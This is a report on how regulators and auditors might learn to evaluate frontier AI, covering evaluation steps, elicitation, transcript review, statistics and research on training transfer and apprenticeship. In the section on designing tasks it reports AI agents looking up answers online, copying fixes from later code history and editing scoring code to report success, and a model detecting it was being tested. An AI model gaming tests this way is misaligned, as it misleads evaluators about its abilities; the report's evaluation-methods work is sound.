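# How regulators and auditors can acquire skill in evaluating frontier AI

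## What an evaluator of frontier AI has to be able to do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluator tests such a model, or the safeguards around it, to find out what it can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a company's network or help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Governments do some of this work. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) inside its standards agency NIST, and the EU has the AI Office, which receives developers' risk reports. Specialist testers outside government include METR and Apollo Research. Auditors check a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, and red-teamers look for failures by acting as an attacker would.

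All of these bodies need people who can do the job well, and few people have ever done it. This report is about how others might learn it, and how anyone would know that they had.

### What the law asks for

The European Commission released its code of practice for general-purpose AI on July 10, 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls it a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models since August 2, 2026. A company that signs the code must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test any model that might pose a large-scale risk, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. The drafters evidently doubted there would be enough of these evaluators. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that searches early and finds nobody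 qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days, may go ahead without them if it counts the missing test as extra uncertainty.

The code also lists what might qualify a member of an evaluation team: a PhD or equivalent experience, a published or widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in a relevant field. All of these describe the person's background rather than how often their tests give correct results.

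Illinois went further in July 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but the statute does not specify how to demonstrate it. Auditors report on the developer's internal controls and compliance with the law, so they might never test a model. But an auditor who could not run a test would probably struggle to recognise a bad one in the developer's files.

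Outside certification cannot yet show that an evaluator has these abilities either. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit AI evaluators yet exist.

### One evaluation, step by step

Experienced teams have caught most of the errors described below in their own and each other's tests. A beginner here means someone who has not yet learned to look for these errors.

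**Stating the threat.** An evaluation should start by identifying a particular harm, who would use the model to cause it and how, and which ability would make the difference. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year, describes designing tests by working back from such pathways. If the worry is an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should resemble what one would type. Beginners tend to pick an existing benchmark and then use the score to draw conclusions about a danger that the benchmark never measured. AISI found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is poor reassurance about the rest.

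**Designing the tasks.** Evaluators can choose among automated question sets, open-ended probing by experts, studies of people working with and without the model, and "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a string hidden in a target computer. The typical flaw is that a model can pass or fail a task for the wrong reason. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of records of AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) and compared their findings with reports from METR, Apollo, AISI and the US centre. Some agents had found the answers to security challenges on blogs. Others had copied a fix from a code repository's later history or edited the scoring code to report success. A scoring bug in METR's own set of tasks had the opposite effect, leading to a 16% underestimate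 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An evaluator has to be able to get a model to show its full ability in a test, which is called elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, covers the main techniques. Evaluators can write prompts that encourage the model to break a problem down, give the model a command line or a web browser, generate many answers and keep the best, or build a scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop and feeds results back to it. These techniques can improve a model's results as much as using five to twenty times the computing power in training. AISI's staff call elicitation "part science, part craft", and they use a working group and evolving norms, as well as a checklist, to handle its more intuitive side. That side is much harder to teach in a course than a checklist is.

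The usual beginner's error is to stop at the first set-up that runs. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 published papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding and other applied fields. Among the full-text articles on models with a switchable reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether the mode was on. Most of the researchers who wrote these papers are not safety testers, and a setting can be sound even if it goes unreported. Still, universities are an obvious place to recruit evaluators, and many academics evidently do not habitually treat the settings as part of the result. The opposite error is to tune the prompts on the same tasks later used for scoring, which inflates the score. AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

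**Running the test safely.** Evaluators often want the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, because refusals hide ability, and they want to give it tools. They therefore run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. But tools that bring out more of the model's ability can also make it harder to contain. A beginner who sees that the model does better with an internet connection may leave the connection open, which gives the model a way out of the sandbox and a way to look up the answers. Smaller leaks can also spoil a result. In one test of harmful agent behaviour, error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested.

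**Reading the transcripts.** A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did, and it can run to dozens of pages for a single attempt. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of AISI, the US centre, METR and others, describes a real case in which models attempted 40 professional-level security challenges ten times each and scored unexpectedly low. When the researchers read a sample of the low-scoring attempts, they found the agent declining key steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway, so the pass rate did not distinguish unwillingness from inability. A search for words such as "sorry" and "not able" caught only a few of these refusals, because models phrase refusals in many ways.

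Evaluators are reportedly often tempted to rush or skip reading transcripts. Nobody can read all of them, so much of the skill is in choosing which to read, such as attempts that ran out of their token allowance (the limit on how much text the model may process), successes with suspiciously few steps, and hard tasks solved by a model that failed easy ones. Problems are common enough to justify the effort. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and again found refusals and faulty tools.

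**Drawing a statistical conclusion.** Any set of tasks is a sample of the situations that matter, so a pass rate needs a margin of error. Evaluators can easily make the mistake of counting repeated attempts as new tasks. Forty challenges attempted ten times each reveal much less about a model's general ability than 400 different challenges would, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again.

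**Judging the developer's claim.** Finally, an evaluator has to decide whether the evidence supports a claim such as "this model gives novices no meaningful help with cyberattacks". Beginners conclude "it cannot do it" from "we did not see it", or forget to check that the company released the version the team tested. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding limited to a named version, configuration and use.

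Time, as well as skill, limits this last step. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Even a good evaluator will produce a limited test in five days, but unlike a poor one, she will know how limited it is and write that down.

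### Two teams and one model

In this invented example, two teams test the same model on the same 50 hacking tasks. Both agreed beforehand that a true pass rate above 40% would call for stronger safeguards before release. Team A uses a plain prompt, a low token limit and the standard version of the model. Team B uses a version that doesn't refuse requests, repairs the tools, allows long attempts, and develops its prompts on a separate set of tasks.

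| | Team A, weak elicitation | Team B, strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 9 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Pass rate | 18% | 62% |
| 95% confidence interval | 10% to 31% | 48% to 74% |
| Conclusion | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions. With p as the pass rate, n as the number of tasks and z = 1.96, the limits are

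(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Both teams did their arithmetic correctly. Team A's whole interval lies below 40% and Team B's lies above it, so each can report its verdict with the usual statistical confidence. But the intervals account only for chance in the selection of tasks, not for ability that the test failed to bring out. Running more tasks would make Team A more confident in the wrong answer. If it had run 500 tasks, with 90 solved, its interval would have narrowed to between 15% and 22%.

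Suppose Team A now reads its 41 failures. In 9 the model refused, in 7 a tool was broken, and in 6 the token allowance ran out, which leaves 19 real failures. Without the 22 spoiled attempts, the team has 9 successes in 28, or 32%, with an interval from 18% to 51%. This correction is rough, because the spoiled tasks may have been harder or easier than the others. But the threshold now lies inside the interval, so the team can correctly tell a regulator "we don't know yet" instead of giving a false all-clear. The team had to think of reading the files, but it didn't need better access or new mathematics.

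### Who can do this now

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. Almost no individual has all of this expertise. They expect that many organisations will not have it either, so they propose a lead auditor who hires subcontractors and is responsible for the whole audit.

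Brundage and colleagues describe the existing supply as a "small pool of technical experts". Many of those experts hold shares in frontier AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. As a compromise, they propose barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also recommend funding a regular public measure of auditing capacity. Kalkar and colleagues likewise find that the pool overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. Hiring from it supplies skill quickly, but makes auditing somewhat less independent and adds few new experts.

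### How to tell whether someone has improved

In 1959 Donald Kirkpatrick, an American scholar of workplace training, proposed four levels of evidence for evaluating training, which trainers still use. Reaction is whether people liked the training. Learning is whether they knew or could do more at the end. Behaviour is whether they work differently once back at work, and results are whether the organisation does its job better. For example, a trainee may rate a course on reading transcripts highly and pass a closing quiz on spotting refusals, but six months later still submit pass rates without having opened a transcript. Only evidence about behaviour would reveal that. For an evaluation body, results would mean that its verdicts on models are more often right.

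That last level is hard to measure because nobody knows the true answer for a new frontier model. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would expose careless work, but two teams that are both weak at eliciting a model's capabilities would still agree with each other. Kalkar and colleagues prefer proficiency tests, in which the organiser knows the correct answer, and would include some unannounced in evaluators' ordinary work. An unannounced test measures what evaluators do routinely, so it comes closer to measuring behaviour than any examination can.

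Studies of training use different scales, so researchers compare them using an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (spread) of the scores. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that trained evaluators find 14 of 20 planted faults on average and untrained ones find 11, with a standard deviation of 5. The effect size is (14 − 11)/5 = 0.6. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained evaluator does better than about 73% of the untrained ones. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An effect size doesn't show which level was measured, and 0.6 on a quiz is a much weaker finding than 0.6 on faults caught at work.

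A regulator or audit firm might try to produce such a gain in four main ways. Short courses teach the methods away from the job, over days or weeks. Secondments post an employee temporarily to an organisation that already does the work. In joint testing exercises, several bodies test the same model with shared methods and compare their findings. Some evaluators can also work inside AI companies with access close to an employee's, which Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to independent evaluators in September 2026.

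## Short courses and how much of them reaches the job

Short courses are the easiest of the four routes to arrange. A regulator can send thirty people on one for a week without negotiating access to a model or lending its staff to anyone. By the end of it, most of them may be able to run a standard test and find a refusal in a transcript. It is less certain that they will still do so months later, at work and under a deadline. Researchers have spent decades studying transfer of training, which means how far people use and maintain on the job what they learned on a course.

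### From the classroom to the job

Most of this research starts from a model that the American researchers Timothy Baldwin and Kevin Ford published in 1988. According to *Writing Knowledge Transfer*, a book for teachers of writing, the trainee, the design of the training and the work environment all affect how much people learn in this model. What they learn must then generalise to situations unlike those on the course, and it must last. QIC-WD's *Training Transfer* (2022), a summary from an American research centre on the child-welfare workforce, calls the second condition "maintenance".

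In the model, course design affects transfer only through what people learn, whereas the trainee's characteristics and the workplace also affect it directly. Suppose Priya and Tom finish the same course on reading transcripts with the same marks. Priya returns to a team that is testing a model the following week, and her manager asks to see the transcripts behind every pass rate. Tom returns to drafting policy and doesn't open a transcript for eight months. A test on the last day of the course could not have detected this difference in how much they would use the training.

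Grossman and Salas's *The transfer of training* (2011) identifies the factors with the most consistent research support. Trainees use more of a course if they are able and motivated, believe they can do the task and expect the course to be useful. Courses work better when they use realistic settings, demonstrate the behaviour they teach, and let people make errors and learn from them. Back at work, people need a chance to use the skill, support from those around them and some follow-up. The people who run a course usually control only its design, while the employer decides who attends and what they do afterwards.

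### Near and far transfer

Near transfer means using a skill on tasks very like those in the training, and far transfer means using it on tasks that look quite different. An evaluator who learned to read transcripts of hacking tests needs only near transfer to read similar transcripts from a newer model. She needs far transfer to judge a developer's written argument that its safeguards would stop a bioterrorist. According to an old theory, the more elements two tasks share, the more skill transfers between them. Training can't anticipate every circumstance of the job, according to a chapter from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Ideally, then, it should also prepare people for some variation.

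Old habits can also interfere with new skills, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. A machine-learning researcher who is used to running a benchmark once, with the default settings, may do the same when testing for a dangerous ability. People usually correct this with experience.

Psychologists have argued about far transfer for a century, partly because they meant different things by the term. Barnett and Ceci's *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) replaces a single scale from near to far with nine dimensions, six of which describe the context. The table applies these six to an imagined two-day workshop in which officials run a prepared hacking test on an older model.

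| Dimension | In the workshop | On the job | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Hacking tasks | Hacking, biology or whatever the threat requires | Near to far |
| Physical context | A training room with the software installed | An office with restricted machines | Medium |
| Time | The same afternoon | Weeks or months later | Far |
| Function | An exercise | A verdict that could delay a product | Far |
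| Social context | Pairs, with an instructor to help | A small team, with a developer disputing its findings | Medium |
| Modality | Slides and guided exercises | Writing code, reading long logs, drafting a report | Medium |

The other three dimensions describe what people learn: the kind of skill (a fixed procedure or a general principle), the kind of improvement that counts (speed, accuracy or a better approach), and how much people have to remember without help. An evaluation workshop probably differs most from the job in the last of these. An instructor tells participants to check a set of failures for refusals, and they find them. Dubois and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent kept declining key steps in security challenges. The researchers began with only an unexpectedly low score, and had to suspect a problem before they could look for one. An exercise that names the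 fault in advance gives no practice in suspecting it.

Downes, in *Major Research Review on Learning Transfer*, quotes a reviewer of the research who concluded that "far transfer hardly ever happens" but that near transfer, to situations similar to the training, can. Barnett and Ceci thought it misguided to look for one answer, since the evidence is good under some conditions and missing under others. Either way, it makes sense for a course to resemble the job by using real logs, the office's own software and a report that somebody will challenge.

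### What the pooled studies found

*Effectiveness of Training in Organizations*, a meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003), combines 397 results from 162 sources published between 1960 and 2000. It leaves out studies that only compared one group of trainees before and after a course, because people can improve for other reasons. The table gives the average results at each of Kirkpatrick's four levels of evidence.

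| What the studies measured | Results pooled | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 15 | 0.60 |
| Learning | 234 | 0.63 |
| Behaviour at work | 122 | 0.62 |
| Results for the organisation | 26 | 0.62 |

The apparent lack of any loss between the classroom and the job may be misleading, because the rows come from different studies and employers that measure behaviour may also run better courses. Arthur and colleagues therefore picked out 17 cases in which researchers had measured both learning and behaviour. In these, the average effect was 0.66 for learning and 0.44 for behaviour, a drop of about a third. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee did better than 75% of untrained people on the test and better than 67% of them at work.

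That gain is still worthwhile, but the 17 cases cover only 839 people, and the effects varied so much that some courses probably changed nothing at work. In the larger set, all but four of the 397 results came from journal articles, and journals tend to favour studies that find an effect. Arthur and colleagues excluded courses for raters, the people who score other people's performance, as too different from ordinary training. An AI evaluator's work has much in common with a rater's, so the averages may be a poor guide to how much an evaluation course would achieve.

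In the same data, lectures did better than most people would expect. For thinking skills, lectures alone had an average effect of 0.71 on behaviour, compared with 0.43 for lectures with discussion, but these numbers aren't a sound basis for ranking the two.

 They come from different courses and rest on only 16 results between them. Still, nothing here supports the common view that lectures are useless.

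Behaviour modelling is a more active method. Trainees watch someone do the task, practise it and get comments. Paul Taylor, Darlene Russ-Eft and Daniel Chan pooled 117 studies of it in 2005 and found the largest effects on learning and smaller ones on behaviour at work. QIC-WD's *Behavior Modeling Training* (2021), which draws on that work, calls the effects on job behaviour modest. It adds that the method works better if trainees set goals for using what they learned and their supervisors also take the training. Most of this research concerns skills such as handling a difficult conversation. The laboratory study *An Application of Behavior Modeling Training to Complex Skill Acquisition* tested the method on a harder task, a computer simulation of an aviation environment. Modelling helped people learn, but little more than rereading the instructions did. It did more for their performance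 on a related task, which is mildly encouraging for evaluators because they rarely see the same test twice.

*Transfer of Training* (Blume, Ford and colleagues, 2010) pooled 89 studies to find what predicts whether people will use their training. According to *The State of Transfer of Training Research*, a later summary by three of the same four researchers (Baldwin, Ford and Blume), conscientious people and people with supportive supervisors used more of their training, while single interventions before or after a course had small effects. Most predictors mattered more for open skills, where people have to choose how to act, than for closed skills, which follow a set procedure. Running a test with standard software is mostly a closed skill, while elicitation, or getting a model to show its full ability, is an open one, so the support of an evaluator's manager probably matters more for elicitation.

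Blume and colleagues also found that correlations came out too high when the same person supplied both measurements on the same occasion. Suppose a questionnaire asks employees how supportive their manager is and how much of a course they use. Someone who is happy at work will tend to give high answers to both, and someone who is fed up will give low answers to both. The two answers then rise and fall together even if support has no effect on use. If r is the true correlation and b is the variance that mood adds to each answer, as a fraction of the real variance, the questionnaire will show

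(r + b) / (1 + b).

With b at 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.47 when the true correlation is 0.2, and 0.33 when the true correlation is zero. An evaluation body can avoid this problem by asking the manager about support and checking records for whether evaluators use what they learned, for example by counting how many transcripts each evaluator opened before reporting a score.

Skills also fade when people don't use them. In 1998, Winfred Arthur, who later led the 2003 study, and other researchers pooled 189 results from 53 articles on this. People who had gone more than a year without practice scored 1.4 standard deviations lower than they had after training. Skill faded more on thinking tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demand accuracy than on tasks that demand speed, which is bad news for evaluators. The Association for Psychological Science's *Learning on the Job*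 says trainees lose "over 90 percent of what they learned" within a year, which may be a misreading of the same result. A person who falls by 1.4 standard deviations drops below about 92% of newly trained people, but that doesn't mean they have lost 92% of the skill. The article's advice to give people frequent chances to practise and to schedule refreshers is still sound.

### The claim that only 10% transfers

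Many people in the training business have heard a figure that had no data behind it, that only 10% of training reaches the job. *Separating Transfer-of-Training Fact from Fiction* (2013) credits two writers on training, Fitzpatrick and Thalheimer, with tracing it to a 1982 article by Georgenson. He raised the figure as a rhetorical question to get readers thinking about transfer, and later writers repeated it as a finding.

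The figure changed as later sources repeated it. Georgenson used it for what people learn in the classroom. Baldwin and Ford's 1988 review applied it to the money companies spend on training. In *Training Transfer*, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) tells federal agencies that research indicates "only about 10-20% of training is transferred", but it doesn't cite any research.

No study could confirm a figure like this without first defining what it is a percentage of. If twenty people learn ten techniques and each later uses two, every trainee has transferred something, but only 20% of the teaching is in use. If instead two people use all ten techniques and the rest use none, only 10% of the trainees have transferred anything. The percentage also depends on who measures it and how long after the course. The 17 cases in Arthur and colleagues' study don't give a percentage either,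 but an effect that falls from 0.66 to 0.44 is hard to reconcile with a 90% loss.

*An investigation of training activities and transfer of training in organizations* (Saks and Belcourt, 2006) gives better-founded numbers. Training professionals at 150 organisations estimated that 62% of employees applied what they had learned immediately after a course, 44% after six months and 34% after a year. *Training ROI requires attention to followup* (Molinaro, 2003) made clear when the survey was new that these were estimates. Nobody observed the employees at work, and trainers may not know what happens a year later and have some reason to be optimistic. The decline is believable, but the 34% figure is too uncertain for a regulator to plan its staffing around.

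Saks and Belcourt also found that transfer was more strongly related to what organisations did before and after a course than to what they did during it. This fits Baldwin and Ford's model. But the same training professionals reported both the activities and the transfer, which Blume and colleagues found inflates correlations.

### Three courses in practice

Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the UK AI Security Institute, developed training for civil servants with a colleague there. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, based on an interview with him, reports that the training has reached more than 400 civil servants and that demand is high. It mentions the training as an example of programmes that give officials a basic understanding of what frontier AI can do, but includes no test scores or information about the officials' later work.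 A count of participants doesn't measure even the lowest of Kirkpatrick's levels, although strong demand suggests that people expect the training to be useful. A basic course wouldn't be meant to produce evaluators, so a fair test would be whether officials who took it ask better questions about the evaluation reports they receive.

The UK government's AI Accelerator goes further into the technology. It began in March 2025 and retrains existing staff for technical jobs such as machine learning engineer. *One year of AI Accelerator* (2026), a post on a government blog, reports 49 graduates in the first year. In the second cohort, 25 people from 17 public bodies presented group projects on subjects such as chatbots and large language models. One participant called the programme "one of the most rewarding learning experiences" of their time in the Civil Service, which is evidence of reaction.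 The projects are some evidence of learning, because the groups had to build something that worked. But the post gives no marks, and a group project may not show who did the work. The post also has no figures on what graduates did back in their departments. The course teaches people to build AI systems rather than to test them for dangerous abilities, though experience building a chatbot will help an evaluator see why one has broken.

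ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is the short course closest to an evaluator's job. It is a bootcamp of about a month in London that trains programmers for technical work on AI safety. In its evaluation exercises, participants define a threat, write test questions with a language model's help, run them in Inspect (the UK institute's open-source testing software) and build simple agents. Its organisers have surveyed participants about the teaching and their own skills, and tracked the jobs they went on to. The surveys measure participants' reactions to the course and their confidence in what they learned. A job offer shows that an employer was impressed, but ARENA selects strong applicants, and some would have got the job anyway.

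None of these courses has published evidence that its graduates do better work than similar people who didn't attend. Collecting that evidence need not be expensive. The Accelerator has more applicants than places, so its organisers could choose among qualified applicants by lottery, offer the others a place on the next course and compare the two groups' work in the meantime. Group size would be a difficulty, because they would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.44 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. A programme that reaches 400 people is large enough for this. With 25 people in each group, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

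### Getting more out of a course

A course can probably teach a new evaluator the vocabulary, the standard software, the statistics of pass rates and the known ways tests go wrong. These are mostly procedures and facts, and a week is enough to learn a fair number of them. Intuition for elicitation will probably take much longer to develop.

Some improvements to a course only require changing the order of activities. Baldwin and colleagues describe a college baseball team whose coach had some players practise against 15 fastballs, then 15 curveballs, then 15 changeups, while others faced the same 45 pitches in mixed order. The first group hit better in practice, but the second hit better in games. An evaluation course could similarly mix transcripts of refusals, broken tools, leaked answers and clean runs, and have trainees work out which is which. Trainees should also commit to a verdict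 before they hear the expert's, because comparing the two shows them what they missed.

People usually prefer practice in blocks and believe they learn more from it, so a course that switches to mixed practice could get worse ratings while producing better evaluators. Baldwin and colleagues suspect that trainers who are judged only on how well a course is received have little reason to care whether the skills transfer to the job. Regulators that choose training by its satisfaction scores give trainers even less reason to care.

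Specific plans also seem to help. In an early study that Baldwin and colleagues cite, sales managers who had decided exactly how and when they would use their training got higher transfer scores than those who hadn't. An evaluator might plan, "If a new model scores below the old one, I will read ten failures before I report it." Her manager can then ask about the ten failures. After her first real test, they could review what she tried and what she overlooked, much as military units do after an exercise. Baldwin and colleagues think such reviews would improve transfer, but they thought researchers had yet to show this for ordinary training.

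There is more evidence for the manager's part, though much of it is correlational. Trainees with supportive supervisors tend to apply more of their training on the job, and behaviour modelling works better when supervisors take the course too. NeoAcademic's *Evaluating Organizational Training Success Improves Later Application by Employees* (2012) describes a study by Saks and Burke in which organisations that checked behaviour and results more often also had better transfer. This correlation doesn't establish the title's causal claim, since employers who care about training may do both. Checking is still worth doing for its own sake. Arthur and colleagues cite a survey in which 78% of organisations measured trainees' reactions and only 7% measured results.

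For an evaluation body, the most useful addition to a course is probably real work soon afterwards. It gives people the opportunity that Tom never had, keeps the skill from fading, and gives a coach something to comment on. A regulator should therefore book the course to end just before its staff have a model to test. If no test is coming, it would do better to wait.

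## Learning by working beside experts

When a regulator times its course well, staff go straight from the classroom into a real test, and somebody has to guide them through it. Many skilled trades do this through apprenticeship, in which a beginner works beside people who know the job and gradually takes over more of it. Researchers have described apprenticeships in detail but have seldom compared apprentices with similar people who learned some other way. The case for training AI evaluators like this therefore relies heavily on evidence from physics, medicine and programming.

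### Starting with small, real tasks

In their 1991 book *Situated Learning*, Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger compared midwives in Mexico, tailors in Liberia, US Navy quartermasters, supermarket butchers and recovering alcoholics. They argued that newcomers learn by "legitimate peripheral participation". New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* describes this as immersion in a community and its ways of acting. In practice, the group accepts newcomers as future members and gives them real tasks that are small enough for a mistake to do little harm.

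The tailors' apprentices learned the steps of making a garment in reverse, starting with finishing work such as buttons and hems, then sewing, and only later cutting the cloth. An apprentice can redo a badly sewn button, but a bad cut wastes the material. By the time apprentices start cutting, they have also handled many finished garments and know what the pieces will be made into.

A new evaluator could likewise start with the last steps of an evaluation, by checking the transcripts behind a finished result or rerunning a completed test to see whether the numbers match. She should design tasks later, because a bad task could mislead a regulator, while a misread transcript wastes only ten minutes of a colleague's time.

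People can work near experts and still learn little from them. Lave and Wenger describe a supermarket where apprentice butchers did real work at a wrapping machine but learned little of the trade, because they couldn't see the experienced butchers cutting meat. An evaluator who launches test runs all day but never hears her senior colleagues argue about a verdict is in much the same position.

### Reading a transcript together

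An apprentice tailor can watch an expert's hands, but someone watching an expert read a transcript can't see the expert's thinking. *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, makes the same point about school subjects, where pupils can't see the thinking they are supposed to imitate. To address this, Collins, Brown and Newman's *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (1987) set out six teaching methods: modelling, coaching, scaffolding, articulation, reflection and exploration. The methods became widely known through a book chapter two years later.

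Suppose Amina has just joined an evaluation team, and Ruth has read thousands of transcripts. An agent has failed to break into a test server, and they need to know why. Ruth begins by modelling, which means reading the transcript aloud and saying what she is thinking. She looks at the last page first, sees that the agent ran out of tokens, and scrolls back to find where it started wasting them. Amina hears her consider an explanation and drop it, a step the finished report would leave out.

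Ruth coaches Amina by watching her read the next transcript and stopping her when she skims past an error message. For the first few weeks Ruth also provides scaffolding by making the job smaller, perhaps by marking the 20 steps worth reading in a log of 300. She withdraws this help as Amina improves.

Ruth also has Amina explain, before hearing Ruth's opinion, why she thinks the agent was unable to finish rather than unwilling, and what would change her mind (articulation). They then compare the notes they made separately on one transcript, and Amina discovers that she believed a tool's success message without checking it, while Ruth had checked (reflection). Eventually Ruth gives her 400 transcripts without a question to answer, and Amina has to decide what is worth investigating (exploration).

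The best evidence that Collins and colleagues offered came from teaching children to read. In a method designed by Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown, a teacher and pupils took turns to summarise a passage, ask questions about it and predict what came next. In a pilot study, poor readers went from 15% to 85% correct on comprehension tests after about 20 sessions. Six months later they had fallen to 60%, but one more session brought them back to 85%. In classroom groups of four to seven, scores rose from about 40% to 80%. Children's reading differs greatly from AI evaluation, although both involve noticing that one has misunderstood a text. The group results are encouraging for teams with only one expert, who could probably teach several newcomers at once.

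### What written instructions leave out

All this takes a lot of an expert's time, and Ruth would spend less of hers if she could write a manual instead. The sociologist Harry Collins (not the Collins of cognitive apprenticeship) has studied how much people can learn from manuals. He studies tacit knowledge, the know-how that its holder can't fully write down and that others learn mainly through contact and practice.

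*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examines how laboratories learned to build a new laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had managed to build it from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Laboratories succeeded after visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff. Of the twelve transfers of knowledge he traced, four involved someone moving to another laboratory for a longer period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser.

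Secrecy was part of the trouble. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory admitted that an article contains enough to prove you did the work but never enough for others to copy it. British universities that saw each other as rivals would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. But often the experts didn't know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which one British group found impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

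In Collins (2000), *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, which appeared as a journal article in 2001, the hard part was a measurement. If you make a sapphire crystal vibrate, its quality factor, Q, measures how slowly the vibration dies away. The time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting size is

τ = Q / (πf),

where f is the frequency. At 40,000 vibrations a second, a Q of 100 million means about 13 minutes, and a Q of 20 million less than three. For some twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values as high as 400 million. Until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures.

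A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Over three weeks of working alone, the Glasgow team tried twenty ways of hanging the crystal and reached only about 20 million. Chekhov then checked his notebooks and told them that this crystal was not as good as he had thought. He came back in June 1999 and worked with them for about 90 hours in one week, and together they passed 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

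The Russians had published their method, and their book mentioned pork fat on the thread that held the crystal, but readers could not learn from it how much fat to use. Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow team found that only some people's skin had suitable grease. Collins sorted what the team learned into the kinds of knowledge in this table. The last column gives possible equivalents in AI evaluation.

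| Kind of knowledge | In the sapphire work | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed: the expert keeps it back, or a paper has no room for it | How good a vacuum to use for trial runs | The prompts a developer uses to get the most out of its own model |
| Mismatched salience: each side thinks different details matter | Using a very short thread | A time limit that one team never thinks to mention |
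| Ostensive: people can show it but not describe it | How much grease is enough | What a half-hearted attempt by an agent looks like |
| Unrecognised: the expert does it without realising that it matters | Some details of the thread and its preparation | A habit of restarting the tools before each long run |
| Uncognizable: nobody can explain how people do it | None, because both groups already shared the language of physics | Following the everyday meaning of an odd sentence in a log |

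The Glasgow physicists thought the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a value if it came up several times in one morning, whereas Chekhov would keep adjusting the set-up for days before he believed it. Beginners in AI evaluation make a similar mistake when they stop at the first set-up that runs. In both cases errors mostly lower the result, because a badly hung crystal loses energy and a badly prompted model gets fewer answers right. But an AI evaluation can also give too high a score, for example when the model finds the answers online.

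Personal contact helped enormously, but it wasn't strictly necessary. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported reproducing the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire. Collins also suggested that scientists state in their papers how many months and failed runs a result took, so that others know how long to persist. Evaluators could easily do the same. Writing "we tried 30 set-ups over three weeks and the score was still rising in the last one" gives the next team a much better idea of the work involved than the final score does.

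### When to trust an expert's intuition

The Glasgow team believed the Russian results after only a few days in Moscow, and kept believing them through months of failed measurements until the high reading in June 1999 proved the team right. Amina may come to trust Ruth just as quickly, but she might never get proof that Ruth's judgement is good. Ruth's confidence isn't much help either. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether their intuitions are right. They were surprised to agree, because Kahneman had spent his career documenting bad judgement and Klein had spent his studying experts who judge well, such as fire commanders.

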